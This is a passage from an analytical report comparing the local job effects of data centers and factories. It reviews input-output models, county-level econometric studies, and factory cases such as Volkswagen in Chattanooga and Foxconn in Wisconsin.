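Magill concludes that choosing the data center typically has no opportunity cost and can be a gain. The total job figures support that, but once both buildings are open, the factory supports almost four times as many jobs and has a higher multiplier. *Powering Innovation*, from the think tank CSIS, says that data centers have fewer workers and shorter local supply chains than factories, which is a likely reason for the difference.

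The data center's lead comes from construction and equipment, especially servers, which Magill expects it to replace about every five years. The number of Ohioans employed as a result depends on how much of the spending on servers stays in Ohio, and most servers come from elsewhere. If the totals are job-years and include one year of operation, the factory would catch up in about 12 years, or somewhat later if each new set of servers brings a lot of local work.

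Comparing a data center and a factory of equal floor area makes sense for an official with one building plot to fill. But it favors the data center on every measure that depends on spending, because a data center's equipment costs far more per square foot. Magill's output figures imply that the data center spends about 2.3 times as much as the factory. A factory big enough to match that spending would support about 8,500 total jobs, close to the data center's 9,691, and would have 570 permanent workers, compared with the data center's 80. For a region short of electricity, a comparison per megawatt would be more useful, and it would probably favor the factory by much more.

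The staffing assumptions are high for both the data center and the factory. Virginia's auditors found about 50 workers in a data center of this size, and the factory would have about 130 at the density Hyundai plans for its Georgia car plant, which is still more than twice as many. Magill also acknowledges that the average factory doesn't represent any real one well, since some kinds of manufacturing have a larger impact than data centers. But for a town that has an offer from a data center and only hopes of a factory, it also matters that the factory may never come.

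The Associated General Contractors of America's *Data Centers* page misreports the study's main number, saying that the Ohio project could support "nearly 9,700 construction jobs during the build phase". Magill's figure of 9,691 covers all jobs, including those at suppliers, restaurants and the data center itself.

### Idle workers and local suppliers

The main objection to these models is that they produce gross figures, which don't subtract workers taken from other employers. An input-output model assumes that a firm with 10% more orders will hire 10% more people and buy 10% more supplies, at the same wages and prices. In the two-industry county, maintenance firms need 80 more workers, and the model assumes they can hire them without taking anyone from a hospital or a homebuilder. But Abilene's contractors lost electricians to the data center and had to train replacements.

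The number of jobs also falls quickly if the suppliers aren't local. If half of the $7 million maintenance contract goes to a company from another state, the indirect jobs fall from 100 to 50, the induced jobs from 40 to about 28, and the total from 190 to 128. If half of the people in those 128 jobs would otherwise have worked elsewhere in the county, and their old employers can't replace them, the net gain from the same data center is 64 jobs, about a third of the original estimate.

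Modelers know about these limits and usually state them. PwC says its results are jobs the industry "supports", not jobs it has newly created, and that they aren't forecasts. It also lists fixed prices and unlimited supply among the method's weaknesses. These caveats are a good defense of PwC, but not of people who use the numbers to sell a project. In talking points from May 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) tells its allies how to answer the claim that data centers aren't real job creators. The answer begins with "4.7 million jobs", which matches PwC's total for 2023. PwC's total estimates how many existing jobs have some connection to the industry, so it can't show how many jobs the industry created.

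Modelers can also reduce the problem of distant suppliers by modeling the county separately from the rest of the state. Sage did this in Maryland and estimated that 256 of the 309 operating jobs would be in Prince George's County. But some of those jobs may go to people who live elsewhere. In its income tax estimate, Sage assumed that residents hold only 33.9% of the county's jobs. At that rate, residents would hold about 87 of the 256. Sage presents the project as a way to help stem the county's job losses, which had cut the number of employed residents by 8,500 in a year.

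The assumption that workers would otherwise be idle is more believable for some places and occupations than for others. Sage notes that unemployment in Prince George's County rose from 1.6% in April 2023 to 4.8% in 2025, partly because the federal government and its contractors cut jobs. A data center could hire some of those people without taking workers from other employers, but it would have a harder time finding 1,500 unemployed electricians there. Gross and net job figures are therefore likely to be closest for guards, cleaners and shop workers in a county with high unemployment, and furthest apart for skilled builders during a construction boom. Checking this requires data on what happened after data centers opened. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* puts the typical county's gain at roughly 100 to 200 jobs.

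Supporters also reply that the models leave out the most important jobs, because they include what a data center buys but not what its customers do with the computing. Dos Santos Filho argues that a fair assessment would include the software companies, hospitals and universities that rely on it. The economy does depend on data centers, and some of those jobs wouldn't exist without them. But a hospital can usually get its computing from a data center hundreds of miles away. Its jobs are therefore a weak reason for any particular county to host a data center, though they are a good reason for the country to have enough of them.

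## County studies of data center openings

Economists can check the models against employment records from counties where data centers have opened. Five groups of researchers have done this in the United States. Their results range from no lasting gain to about 4% more jobs across the county, which would be about 4,000 more jobs in a county with 100,000.

### Data centers choose counties that are already growing

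Employment records show how many jobs a county had after a data center opened, but researchers have to estimate from other counties how many it would have had otherwise. Comparable counties are hard to find because companies choose sites with high-voltage power, fiber-optic cable and suitable land, and places that have these often attract other employers too.

In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) found that private employment grew by 13.6% between 2003 and 2007 in counties that later got a large data center, and by 7.8% in counties that didn't. Pay was also already 30% higher in the future host counties, which typically had about eight times as many jobs.

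If two counties with 100,000 jobs each kept growing at those rates for another four years, the first would have 113,600 jobs and the second 107,800. If a data center with no employees had opened in the first county at the start of that period, a researcher who only compared the counties' job totals would credit the data center with 5,800 jobs.

When Bahar and Wright ran a standard regression that didn't adjust for counties' earlier growth, data centers appeared to raise private employment by 15%. The estimate fell to about 4% once they matched counties on earlier growth.

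The problem is probably worse for colocation data centers. According to *The Contours of the Cloud*, an MIT thesis on how operators choose sites, colocation companies favor well-connected places near cities, while hyperscale locations are harder to predict. Many other things have helped such well-connected places grow.

### Similar methods, opposite answers

A common remedy is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in a comparison county from the change in the host county:

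effect = (host after − host before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If information jobs rise from 1,000 to 1,150 in the host county after a data center opens, and from 1,000 to 1,100 in the comparison county, the estimated effect is 50 jobs. This estimate is correct only if jobs in both counties would have grown by the same amount without the data center, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can test whether jobs in the two counties were growing similarly before the opening, but they have to assume that this would have continued.

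In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks applied this method to the 254 counties of Texas. Hicks took the dates from the state's register of data centers with tax breaks and used employment records through the end of 2024. More than 90% of the estimated effects came from comparisons with counties that never got a data center.

| Industry | Estimated jobs per new data center | Statistically significant |
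|---|---|---|
| All information businesses | Slightly below zero | No |
| Data processing and hosting | 153 | No |
| Computing infrastructure and hosting | 46 | No |
| Computer systems design | 18 | No |
| Nonresidential building | 195 | Yes |

The construction result is the firmest, because host counties and the others had similar trends in nonresidential building before the data centers came. But it isn't a net figure for construction as a whole. Hicks points out that the same crew can pour concrete for houses, utilities and commercial buildings within a few months, so some of the 195 may have left other building work. The method couldn't measure the net effect, because total construction employment was already following a different trend in the host counties than in the others.

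Hicks's reading of the information results as zero is too strong for data processing. The estimate of 153 jobs has a wide margin of error and is consistent with either no gain or a gain of 150. The second and third rows of the table cover nearly the same businesses, so the gap between 153 and 46 comes mostly from the imprecision of the estimates. No statistical method could reliably detect the 50 or so workers of a typical data center building in a county the size of Dallas.

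Hicks's better argument for a small net effect is that the information sector as a whole didn't grow. New data center jobs may have replaced jobs at telephone and cable companies, sometimes with the same people doing similar work under a new industry label. Nationally, data processing gained 256,000 jobs after 2010 while wired telecommunications lost 294,000.

The Texas results also suggest that a careful input-output model doesn't have to exaggerate job numbers. Hicks cites a model for Sarpy County, Nebraska, that predicted a data center would create 154 construction jobs a year and 37 operating jobs, not far from the Texas estimates.

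The study has since been expanded into a journal article, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026). The article found a short-term rise in construction employment growth and a brief rise in information and professional services before the data centers began operating, but no lasting gain in any of these sectors. An earlier column from the Ball State Center for Business and Economic Research had allowed that large data centers might be an exception, but the article found that neither large nor small ones attracted clusters of technology jobs.

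Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng also compared counties before and after an opening, but across the whole country, and got a much more favorable answer. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers benefit better-off cities and towns more than rural areas*, argue that places with strong economies gain the most. Their account in Fortune (2026) gives the averages for a county's first data center, measured against similar counties without one:

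| Outcome | First three years | Longer term |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Wages | 1.1% | 5% |
| Business establishments | 1% | 4.7% |

One of the researchers told KERA News (*Are data centers actually going to help the economy?*, 2026) that the gains went beyond construction and grew over time, which they took as evidence of modest spillovers to other businesses. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* calls the gains "real, economically meaningful."

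The gap would also widen slowly if the host counties had kept growing faster for other reasons. In Bahar and Wright's data, future host counties were growing about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than other counties. If a researcher's choice of similar counties removed three-quarters of that advantage, the remaining quarter would still add up to about 3.6% over ten years, almost exactly Yue and Zeng's long-term result. Their estimate may still be right, but the matching has to be extremely good for an estimate of this size to mean much.

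Hicks's work on Texas doesn't refute Yue and Zeng either. Hicks tried to estimate the effect on total employment, but the host counties failed the parallel-trends test. Hicks then traced employment for two years before and after an opening and found no gain. But Yue and Zeng found that employment rose only 0.9% in the first three years, so two years would be too short to see most of the effect they report.

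### Does more data center capacity bring more jobs?

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of each county's data centers by their cumulative revenue, whereas a study of openings treats a small server building and a huge campus alike. It covers about 3,100 counties and compares employment in 1995 with that in later years, up to 2020.

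The analysis dealt with site selection by using what economists call an instrument, something that influences where data centers go but has no other effect on local employment. The first step predicts each county's data center growth from the instrument alone, which leaves out whatever else made the county attractive. The second step tests whether counties with more predicted growth gained more jobs.

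In the May 2026 version, Alvarez and colleagues based their predictions on how close a county was to long-distance fiber and on its share of the country's college-educated city dwellers in 1980. They combined these with the growth of data centers in China and the rest of the world, which no American county could have caused.

Researchers found that a one-unit rise in the logarithm of data center revenue, which means multiplying revenue by about 2.7, increased total employment by 3.9%. Doubling a county's data center revenue would therefore increase employment by about 2.7%. This interpretation works only for counties that already had data centers, because doubling zero revenue still gives zero.

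The estimate had two serious problems. First, cities with many graduates in 1980 did well over the next few decades for reasons unrelated to data centers, which made that half of the instrument a poor one. Second, when the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect fell to 2.6%, with a margin of error from about −0.5% to 5.7%, and was no longer statistically significant. The effect on construction nearly disappeared. Some of the original 3.9% may therefore have arisen because fast-growing states such as Texas have many data centers.

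The May paper also includes an estimate based only on whether a county ever had a data center. It implies that having one led to about 19% more jobs by 2020, or 19,000 more in a county that would otherwise have 100,000. The researchers treat this estimate as a diagnostic. It is useful for that purpose because no plausible number of guards and technicians could lead to 19,000 jobs.

In the latest version, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the instrument. The new one combines the growth of large data centers abroad with whether a place had terrain that made long fiber routes cheap to build and whether it had an access point into the network. It doesn't systematically predict how counties were doing before the data center boom, which is an important test. The effect on total employment is still positive, as are the effects on payroll and wages. Construction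 gains are again stronger in the early years.

This is probably the best evidence that data centers raise a county's total employment at all. But the 3.9% figure comes from the old instrument, and people who quote it should say so. The new instrument may also have a weakness. Cheap fiber routes often follow railroad lines across easy terrain, which suits warehouses too, and the boom in online shopping filled many such places with warehouses in the same years. A test on earlier decades wouldn't detect the effect of those warehouses.

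*This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (Corbett, 2026) describes an MIT Center for Real Estate study of 1,584 data centers that opened between 2000 and 2023. Local employment rose slightly in the first couple of years and faster after three to five years. It eventually rose by about 2.74 jobs per megawatt of capacity. Most of the gains were in transportation and warehousing and in professional and technical services, while retail and restaurants gained little.

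The warehouse jobs might come from handling equipment, or warehouse companies might have been looking for the same cheap land. The weak result for shops and restaurants suggests that the input-output models overestimate induced jobs.

Even so, 2.74 jobs per megawatt is believable. Virginia's data centers have 1.6 workers per megawatt on site, which would leave about 1.1 jobs per megawatt off site. At that rate, a 50 MW data center would bring 137 jobs in total, compared with the 740 that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicted for the same size. The Chamber counted jobs across a whole state, but jobs outside the local area are unlikely to explain most of the fivefold gap.

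The rate is less useful for the biggest new projects. At 2.74 jobs per megawatt, Meta's 1,000 MW campus in El Paso would bring 2,740 jobs, about nine times the number of permanent workers Meta expects there. The data centers in the MIT study were mostly much smaller and probably had more staff per megawatt.

### How 4,400 jobs became 100 to 200

Bahar and Wright have published the most detailed work on the subject, and their main result changed completely between May and August 2026.

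A study in May used synthetic control, a method that compares each host county with a weighted mix of counties without large data centers. The mix might be 60% one county and 40% another, with the weights chosen so that its employment followed the host's as closely as possible before the opening. The estimated effect is the gap in employment between the host and the mix after the opening. This method handles different growth rates better than ordinary difference-in-differences, but it can't correct for a boom that began around the time of the opening for some other reason.

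The sample covered about 770 data centers and 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. After six years, private employment in these counties was 4.2% higher than in the synthetic comparison counties. In the median county, that was a difference of about 4,400 jobs, including 700 in construction and 500 in the information sector. Wages were about 3% higher.

The paper contained signs that the estimate of 4,400 was too high. About half of the host counties had only one large data center, and the median was two. Two data centers would employ 250 people at 125 workers each, the midpoint of the range Bahar and Wright used for hyperscale sites. Excluding construction jobs, the estimate implies nearly 15 jobs in the county for every one on site, compared with PwC's multiplier of 5.5 for the whole industry.

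In one set of estimates, total employment rose by 4% to 5% whether a county had one large data center, two or three, or at least four. Bahar and Wright concluded that the gain comes from the first data center. A simpler explanation is that data centers tend to open in counties where much of this growth would have happened anyway.

Bahar and Wright's test for displacement raises the same doubt. To see whether host counties were taking jobs from their neighbors, they repeated the analysis for commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market. Employment rose by 1.7%, which they took as evidence against displacement. But the average zone with a data center had about 780,000 jobs, so a 1.7% rise is about 13,000 jobs, three times the gain in the median host county. A few data centers seem unlikely to have caused a gain that large.

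Bahar and Wright reported another failed check. They used high-voltage substations as an instrument for data center growth, but the instrument also predicted growth in manufacturing and finance, which data centers shouldn't affect much. They rightly stopped treating the results from this instrument as solid evidence.

The researchers gradually became less confident in their estimates. In an excerpt for the magazine Site Selection, also called *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, they kept the 4% to 5% gain in total employment but described the 22% rise in information jobs as the "least settled" of their findings. On August 10, 2026, Brookings then published a revised brief with new results for employment, wages and home prices.

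The revision uses about 1,500 data centers, roughly twice as many as before. It also adds a comparison group of places where a company announced a data center and later canceled it, with 52 such projects in all. Economists have studied factories in a similar way, by comparing the winning county with the runner-up. A place that a data center company had already picked should have the power, land and growth prospects that these companies want, so it is a fairer comparison than a county that no company considered.

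In the first decade after a data center opened, employment rose 56% in data processing and as much as 43% in telecommunications, relative to comparison counties. Brookings estimates that this amounts to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages didn't change, while home prices rose 2% to 5%, so a renter who doesn't get one of the new jobs could end up worse off.

The drop from 4,400 to between 100 and 200 exaggerates the change, because the first figure covers every private job in the county and the second seems to cover only the industries closest to data centers. In the May sample, the median county had around 2,200 information jobs, about 14% of them in data processing. A 56% increase in data processing jobs would be about 175 jobs, which fits the new range. The fair comparison is with May's estimate of 500 information jobs, so the estimate for the closest industries fell by more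 than half rather than by 95%.

Bahar and Wright's revised brief doesn't repeat the 4% to 5% estimate for total employment or replace it, so that estimate is no longer their current finding. The revision doesn't rule out job gains in other industries, but unchanged wages make a gain of thousands of jobs less likely, because employers who suddenly needed 4,400 more people would normally have to raise pay.

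Canceled projects are an imperfect comparison. They would make the benefits of data centers look too large if companies dropped the projects because the local economy was weakening, and too small if prosperous suburbs fought them off. Also, 52 is a small number to compare with 1,500. Still, the change of comparison group was a clear improvement, and it produced a figure close to what the on-site staffing would suggest. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, but they seem unlikely to have influenced the revision, since it made their data centers look less valuable to their host counties.

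### Hyperscale and colocation sites

Bahar and Wright were among the first to estimate the effects of hyperscale and colocation data centers separately. In May, they found that information jobs rose by 43% in counties with only hyperscale sites and fell by 5% in counties with only colocation sites, though the fall could easily be due to chance.

Hyperscale sites tend to be in smaller counties, where the same number of new jobs is a larger percentage increase. Their median host county had 36,000 private jobs, compared with 366,000 for colocation sites, and the 43% rise amounted to only about 290 jobs. When Bahar and Wright compared counties of similar size, information jobs still rose by 29% around hyperscale sites and didn't rise around colocation sites, so county size doesn't fully explain the difference.

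The estimated effects on total employment were 3.3% for hyperscale counties and 1.9% for colocation counties. In the median hyperscale county, which had four large data centers, 3.3% is about 1,200 jobs, which is high but possible. In the median colocation county, 1.9% is about 7,000 jobs, which isn't plausible for buildings whose tenants mostly work elsewhere.

It is less clear which businesses grow around a hyperscale site. The May paper suggested local suppliers, such as fiber contractors and firms that manage networks. A week later, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) attributed most of the difference to internet publishing and search companies. Employment in that category rose 49% in hyperscale counties and fell 4% in colocation counties. Telecommunications grew strongly around both types. In the August revision, telecommunications grew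 only around hyperscale sites, and data processing grew around both.

Hyperscale sites have better results in every version, but the industry that accounts for those results differs between versions, so there is reason to be wary of any specific promise about a technology cluster.

The job advertisements that Bahar and Wright collected near 99 hyperscale sites are also hard to interpret. Ads from other data processing companies nearly tripled within 5 kilometers of a new site. Data center companies benefit from sharing fiber and power lines, so this increase mostly means that data centers attract more data centers. Ads from streaming and media companies fell by 27% within 5 kilometers and rose by 133% between 5 and 10 kilometers. Ads from web search companies fell by 41% between 5 and 10 kilometers and rose by 59% in the next band out. Bahar and Wright think each industry settles at its own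 distance, but several of these estimates rest on only 10 to 20 sites, so the differences could just as well be noise.

For a county choosing between a hyperscale and a colocation site, the evidence slightly favors hyperscale. The likely advantage is some extra telecommunications jobs, probably fewer than 100. A colocation company that planned to employ 80 more people on site could offset that advantage.

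### Metropolitan and rural counties

Yue and Zeng found that employment rose by 4.1% in metropolitan counties and barely changed elsewhere. They attribute the difference to metropolitan areas already having the contractors, equipment suppliers, professional firms and skilled workers that a data center needs. In a rural county, the operator has to bring these in from outside, and most of the money spent on them leaves the county.

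Bahar and Wright's May paper appears to show the opposite, with gains of 5.6% in rural counties and 3.3% in urban ones, but it defines "rural" differently. Its rural group is the half of its host counties with the fewest private jobs. The median host county had about 100,000 private jobs, so that group must include many places that Yue and Zeng would call metropolitan. The August revision doesn't report separate figures for rural and urban areas.

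Yue and Zeng's explanation makes sense, since even Abilene ran short of electricians. But their 4.1% is a doubtful estimate of data centers' effect. It would mean 20,500 more jobs in a metropolitan county with 500,000, even though a data center is a very small part of such an economy. Metropolitan counties also differ in many ways that affect growth.

A data center that adds 100 jobs to a county with 500,000 raises employment by 0.02%, which no study could detect. In a county with 5,000 jobs, it raises employment by 2%, which should be detectable if enough such counties have data centers. Yue and Zeng's finding of almost no gain outside metropolitan areas is therefore a warning for rural officials. Either the new jobs are very few, or commuters take them, or local employers lose workers and can't replace them.

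Commuting makes the local effects harder to measure because some records count jobs where people work and others count income where they live. A rural county could gain 100 jobs while most of the pay goes to households in the next county.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Effect of what | Measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | Each new data center | Jobs in selected industries | No significant information gain; 195 nonresidential building jobs |
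| Yue and Zeng | First data center in the county | All jobs | 3.5% more |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Growth in data center revenue | All jobs | 3.9% more per unit of log revenue; 2.6% and not significant within states |
| MIT Center for Real Estate | Capacity | Local jobs | 2.74 per megawatt |
| Bahar and Wright, May | First large data center | All private jobs | 4% to 5% more |
| Bahar and Wright, August | First large data center | Jobs in closely related industries | About 100 to 200 |

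The studies disagree partly because some measure the jobs that follow a county's first data center, while others measure the jobs from each opening. Suppose a county gets its first data center in 2012 and four more over the next decade, and each brings 100 jobs. A study of first openings would attribute all 500 jobs to the 2012 opening, while a study of each opening would report 100. Both figures are correct, but a county considering a single data center needs the second. In Bahar and Wright's May sample, about half of the counties later got more large data centers, and the average was almost five.

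The choice of comparison matters more. Estimates tend to be highest when researchers compare hosts with counties that data center companies may not have wanted, and lower when the comparison is stricter. Bahar and Wright's estimate fell from 15% to about 4% when they matched counties on earlier growth, and their estimated effect on total employment disappeared when they compared hosts with counties where projects were canceled. Alvarez and colleagues' estimate fell from 3.9% to 2.6% when they compared counties within the same state. Their new instrument still gives a positive effect, so some gain in total employment remains likely, though not one of 3% or 4% in a large county.

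The estimates also agree more closely in numbers of jobs than in percentages. A 50 MW data center would bring 137 jobs at the MIT rate. Bahar and Wright's revision gives 100 to 200 for a typical county, and Hicks's uncertain estimate for data processing is 153. These figures cover different industries and agree partly by luck, but a county expecting an ordinary data center could reasonably plan on a lasting gain of 100 to 200 jobs, or fewer if it is rural.

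These studies give counties little evidence about the largest AI campuses because their data end too early. The MIT data end in 2023, the Texas data and Bahar and Wright's data end in 2024, and the data in the May version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper end in 2020. None of these datasets include the thousands of construction workers who came to Abilene in 2025.

Future studies will probably find much larger construction effects, since 6,000 builders would show up clearly in the employment records of a county that size. The effect on permanent jobs could be larger or smaller, since AI campuses have more workers per site but fewer per megawatt. Hicks and colleagues also argue that computers for training AI can be far from the people who use them, so technology companies have little reason to move near the data centers. That argument applies better to the new campuses than to most of the Texas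 data centers in their study, many of which opened before the AI boom.

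## What factory openings have delivered

Critics of data centers usually argue that a factory would employ more people, and company plans support this. Hyundai expects to employ 8,500 people at its factory in Georgia, while Meta expects to employ 300 at its data center in El Paso. Both figures are forecasts, however. Economists who have studied how large plants affect their counties generally find that the plants' own jobs arrive, but they find much less evidence of the thousands of other jobs that officials expect to follow.

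### Winning counties and runners-up

A company planning a large factory typically starts with dozens of possible sites and narrows them to two or three finalists. The magazine Site Selection used to name the winner and the runners-up in a feature called "Million Dollar Plants". *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) used these articles to compare 47 counties that won a plant with 73 that narrowly lost one. The losing counties show what might have happened in the winning ones without the plant, much as canceled projects did in Brookings' data center study.

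Five years after the new plant opened, older factories in the winning counties produced 12% more from the same labor, buildings, machinery and materials than those in the losing counties. The gain was larger at factories that used similar technology to the new plant or drew on the same pool of workers. Buying from the new plant or selling to it made little difference, which suggests that a big factory doesn't help mainly through its suppliers.

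The 12% figure measures productivity, not jobs. A factory that becomes more productive might win orders and hire people, or it might make the same goods with 11% fewer workers. Greenstone and colleagues also found that new factories opened and labor costs rose in the winning counties, so employment there probably grew. But the results varied widely, and productivity fell in some of those counties.

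Later studies disagree about how typical these gains are. Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues found the same gains and showed that they spread to distant factories owned by the same companies. Patrick (2016), in *Identifying The Local Economic Development Effects Of Million Dollar Facilities*, compared the winning counties with similar counties nearby instead of the runners-up. That comparison did better in tests and showed only a modest increase in new economic activity. Patrick and Partridge (2022), in *Agglomeration Spillovers and Persistence*, found little evidence that the average heavily subsidized plant makes its neighbors more productive, though manufacturing's share of the winning counties was still somewhat higher twenty years later. As with data centers, the results depend heavily on which counties researchers use for comparison.

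### The plant's own jobs and everyone else's

*Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) looked directly at jobs, using data on 543 large subsidy deals from 2002 to 2017. Companies promised an average of about 1,500 jobs in these deals. Winning counties gained about 1,100 more jobs in the plant's own industry than runner-up counties did, several times the 100 to 200 jobs that Brookings estimates for data centers.

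Slattery and Zidar found no clear gain in jobs in the rest of the county. Their central estimate was a loss of 1,920 jobs, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 12,300 to a gain of about 8,500. The average county in the study had roughly 280,000 other jobs, so a plant with 1,100 workers could have led to another 2,000 jobs in shops and services without a detectable effect in the results. Gains like this could also go undetected in studies of data centers.

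In 2008 Volkswagen promised 2,000 jobs at its plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and state officials projected 14,000 in total, a multiplier of 7. Employment in transportation equipment manufacturing, which includes cars, then rose from about 750 to nearly 3,500 in the surrounding county, so Volkswagen and its suppliers seem to have delivered more than the 2,000. The other 12,000 jobs are much harder to find. A simple comparison with Huntsville, Alabama, the runner-up for the plant, suggests that the county lost almost 8,800 jobs overall. A car plant obviously wouldn't cause that loss, but employment in two counties can diverge by thousands of jobs for reasons unrelated to one employer.

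Slattery and Zidar did find wider job gains when they ran their method on the plants from the older studies. Researchers had chosen those plants for the size of the investment, whereas Slattery and Zidar chose theirs for the size of the subsidy. Large subsidies don't always go to large factories, and many recent ones have gone to offices and distribution centers.

### Who gets the jobs

Factories may well be more useful than data centers to people without degrees. In *The Effect of Large Firm Entry on Wage Distribution and Skill Demand*, Abdelfattah and O'Kane (2023) studied large projects that opened between 2013 and 2019, about half of them factories. The average project involved an investment of $333 million and was expected to employ 1,105 people. Total employment didn't rise measurably in the counties that won the projects, but job advertisements there became slightly more likely to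 ask for only a high-school diploma, and advertised pay fell a little. Abdelfattah and O'Kane think local employers lowered their requirements because they were competing with the new firms for staff.

The jobs at a new plant may not go to people who already lived in the county. *Who Benefits from Million Dollar Plants?* followed workers from 2000 to 2015 in counties that won a plant and in the runner-up counties. People working in the winning counties became 1.2% more likely to work in the plant's industry, but this took about nine years, and the original residents were no more likely to have a job than residents of the losing counties. The promised jobs seem to have gone largely to people from elsewhere. Critics often ask whether locals will get the jobs at a data center, and the same question applies to car plants.

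### How many other jobs come with a factory job?

The most widely quoted figure for how many other local jobs a factory job creates comes from the economist Enrico Moretti, one of the three researchers behind the 12% estimate. In a 2010 paper, Moretti divided a city's economy into businesses that sell mainly to outsiders, such as car manufacturers, and businesses that sell mainly to locals, such as bakeries. He estimated that each extra manufacturing job leads to about 1.6 jobs in businesses that sell mainly to locals, for a total of 2.6. Later estimates tend to be lower, and some are only half an additional job, for a total of 1.5.

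Part of the effect comes from wages. A plant that pays 1,000 people $60,000 each has a payroll of $60 million a year, and much of that goes to local landlords, mechanics and restaurants. A data center that pays 100 people $80,000 each has a payroll of $8 million.

A factory's suppliers can add more local jobs. Car plants need bulky parts at short notice, so parts makers often build nearby, as they have around Hyundai's plant in Georgia. A data center also needs local electricians and repair firms, but its servers and transformers can come from another continent.

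Bahar and Wright calculated in May 2026 that each data center job brings about 2.3 other jobs, which would be more than Moretti's figure for manufacturing. But the calculation relies on the 4% to 5% rise in total employment that they left out of their August revision, so it isn't good evidence that data centers have the higher multiplier.

### Equal investment and equal jobs

Comparing a factory with a data center can give very different results depending on what is held equal. The average car-manufacturing deal in Slattery and Zidar's data promised 2,768 jobs from an investment of $855 million, or roughly $1.1 billion in today's money. The table shows how many jobs the same investment would create in a data center, at the $25 million per job that Amazon plans in Missouri, and in a chip plant, at Micron's $11 million per job. The totals use the same low and high multipliers for all three.

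| $1.1 billion invested in | Permanent jobs | Total with a multiplier of 1.5 | Total with a multiplier of 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car manufacturing | 2,768 | 4,150 | 7,200 |
| Chip plant | 100 | 150 | 260 |
| Data center | 44 | 66 | 114 |

No plausible multiplier would bring the data center's job total up to the car plant's. To match even the car plant's lower figure, the data center would need 94 total jobs for each person on site, but PwC's national multiplier is 5.5. The car plant figure is probably too high for a new plant today, because some of the older deals were expansions and factories have become more automated. At Hyundai's current rate of jobs per dollar invested, $1.1 billion would bring about 1,200 permanent jobs, still 27 times as many as the data center.

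Suppose a factory and a data center each have 100 permanent workers. Magill's Ohio study, which used the same model for both, applied a multiplier of 2.86 to the factory and 2.27 to the data center, so the factory would support 286 jobs and the data center 227. That gap could easily reverse if the data center paid much better, as STACK's in New Mexico does compared with the nearby meat plant. The data center would also need far more construction, since it would cost about $2.5 billion at Amazon's cost per permanent job, while the factory would cost $90 million at Hyundai's.

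A factory's advantage over a data center as a source of local jobs comes almost entirely from employing more people. If each would hire 100 people, a county has little reason to prefer the factory on employment grounds.

### Chip and battery plants

Recent studies of chip plants show job gains much closer to those from a data center. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside nearly $53 billion of federal money to revive American chip production. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026) summarizes a study that compared counties with chip facilities to other counties with high-tech employers and found that the law added about 110 chip jobs per affected county. The estimate was about 180 when the study compared counties with chip factories to counties that had only other kinds of chip facilities. Nonresidential construction gained another 136 to 203 jobs.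 An earlier version of the study, by Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025), found no statistically significant effect on total county employment.

These estimates are almost the same as Brookings' 100 to 200 jobs for data centers, but the two aren't quite comparable because the factory estimates average over many counties where no new plant had opened yet. A county that gets a finished chip factory should gain more. Some of the gains may not have lasted, since national employment in the chip industry fell from above 200,000 in 2024 to about 190,000 in early 2025.

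Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, is further along. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and its American rival Intel have committed about $300 billion there through the 2030s. *Where the CHIPS Fall* (Wu and Liu, 2026) compared the county with a weighted mix of similar counties and found no measurable net change in chip manufacturing jobs. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people by early 2025, but Intel was cutting staff.

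Most of the growth was elsewhere, with about 9,700 new jobs in construction and about 7,100 in eight industries that supply chip plants, mainly wholesale trade and technical services such as engineering. An online summary of *Where the CHIPS Fall* gives a somewhat lower total, of 11,600 to 16,400. The construction jobs will end when building stops, as they will at data centers. The supplier jobs are a better sign for factories, and Wu and Liu expect some suppliers to start manufacturing in the county once the plants are bigger. But the study covers one fast-growing county during the recovery from the pandemic, so part of the gain may have other causes.

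Battery plants need more people than data centers do. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's bet on electric vehicles, found that employment at the country's battery companies rose from 983 in 2018 to 12,058 in 2024. These companies had assets of about 540 million forints (roughly $1.5 million) per worker, similar to the figure for Toyota's battery plant in North Carolina. The employment increase doesn't subtract jobs lost elsewhere. Employment at Western-owned exporters in Hungary fell by about a fifth over the period, and some of their former workers may have moved to the battery plants.

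### Factories that shrink or never open

Many announced factory jobs never appear. E2's *Clean Economy Works September 2025 Analysis Memo* (2025) counted 42 American clean-energy projects that companies canceled, closed or scaled back in the first nine months of 2025. These projects represented $24.3 billion of investment and 20,836 jobs, about 500 per project. The battery maker Natron, for example, shut its Michigan plant and dropped a planned $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina. E2 is a business group that campaigns for clean-energy policies, so it has a reason to publicize the losses, and its total includes both existing jobs and promised ones. Even so, with 42 such projects in nine months, counties have reason to be cautious about a factory that hasn't broken ground.

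Data center companies also cancel projects, and Brookings found 52 such cases. But a county usually loses many more expected jobs when a company cancels a factory than when one cancels a data center.

### Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin

In 2017 the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised to spend $10 billion on a display factory in Mount Pleasant, a village south of Milwaukee, and to employ 13,000 people. Wisconsin offered about $3 billion in incentives. By the end of 2019, the state could confirm only 281 qualifying employees. In 2021 Foxconn and the state agreed on a much smaller project, with 1,454 jobs and up to $80 million in state tax credits. Foxconn's workforce has since grown to roughly 1,000.

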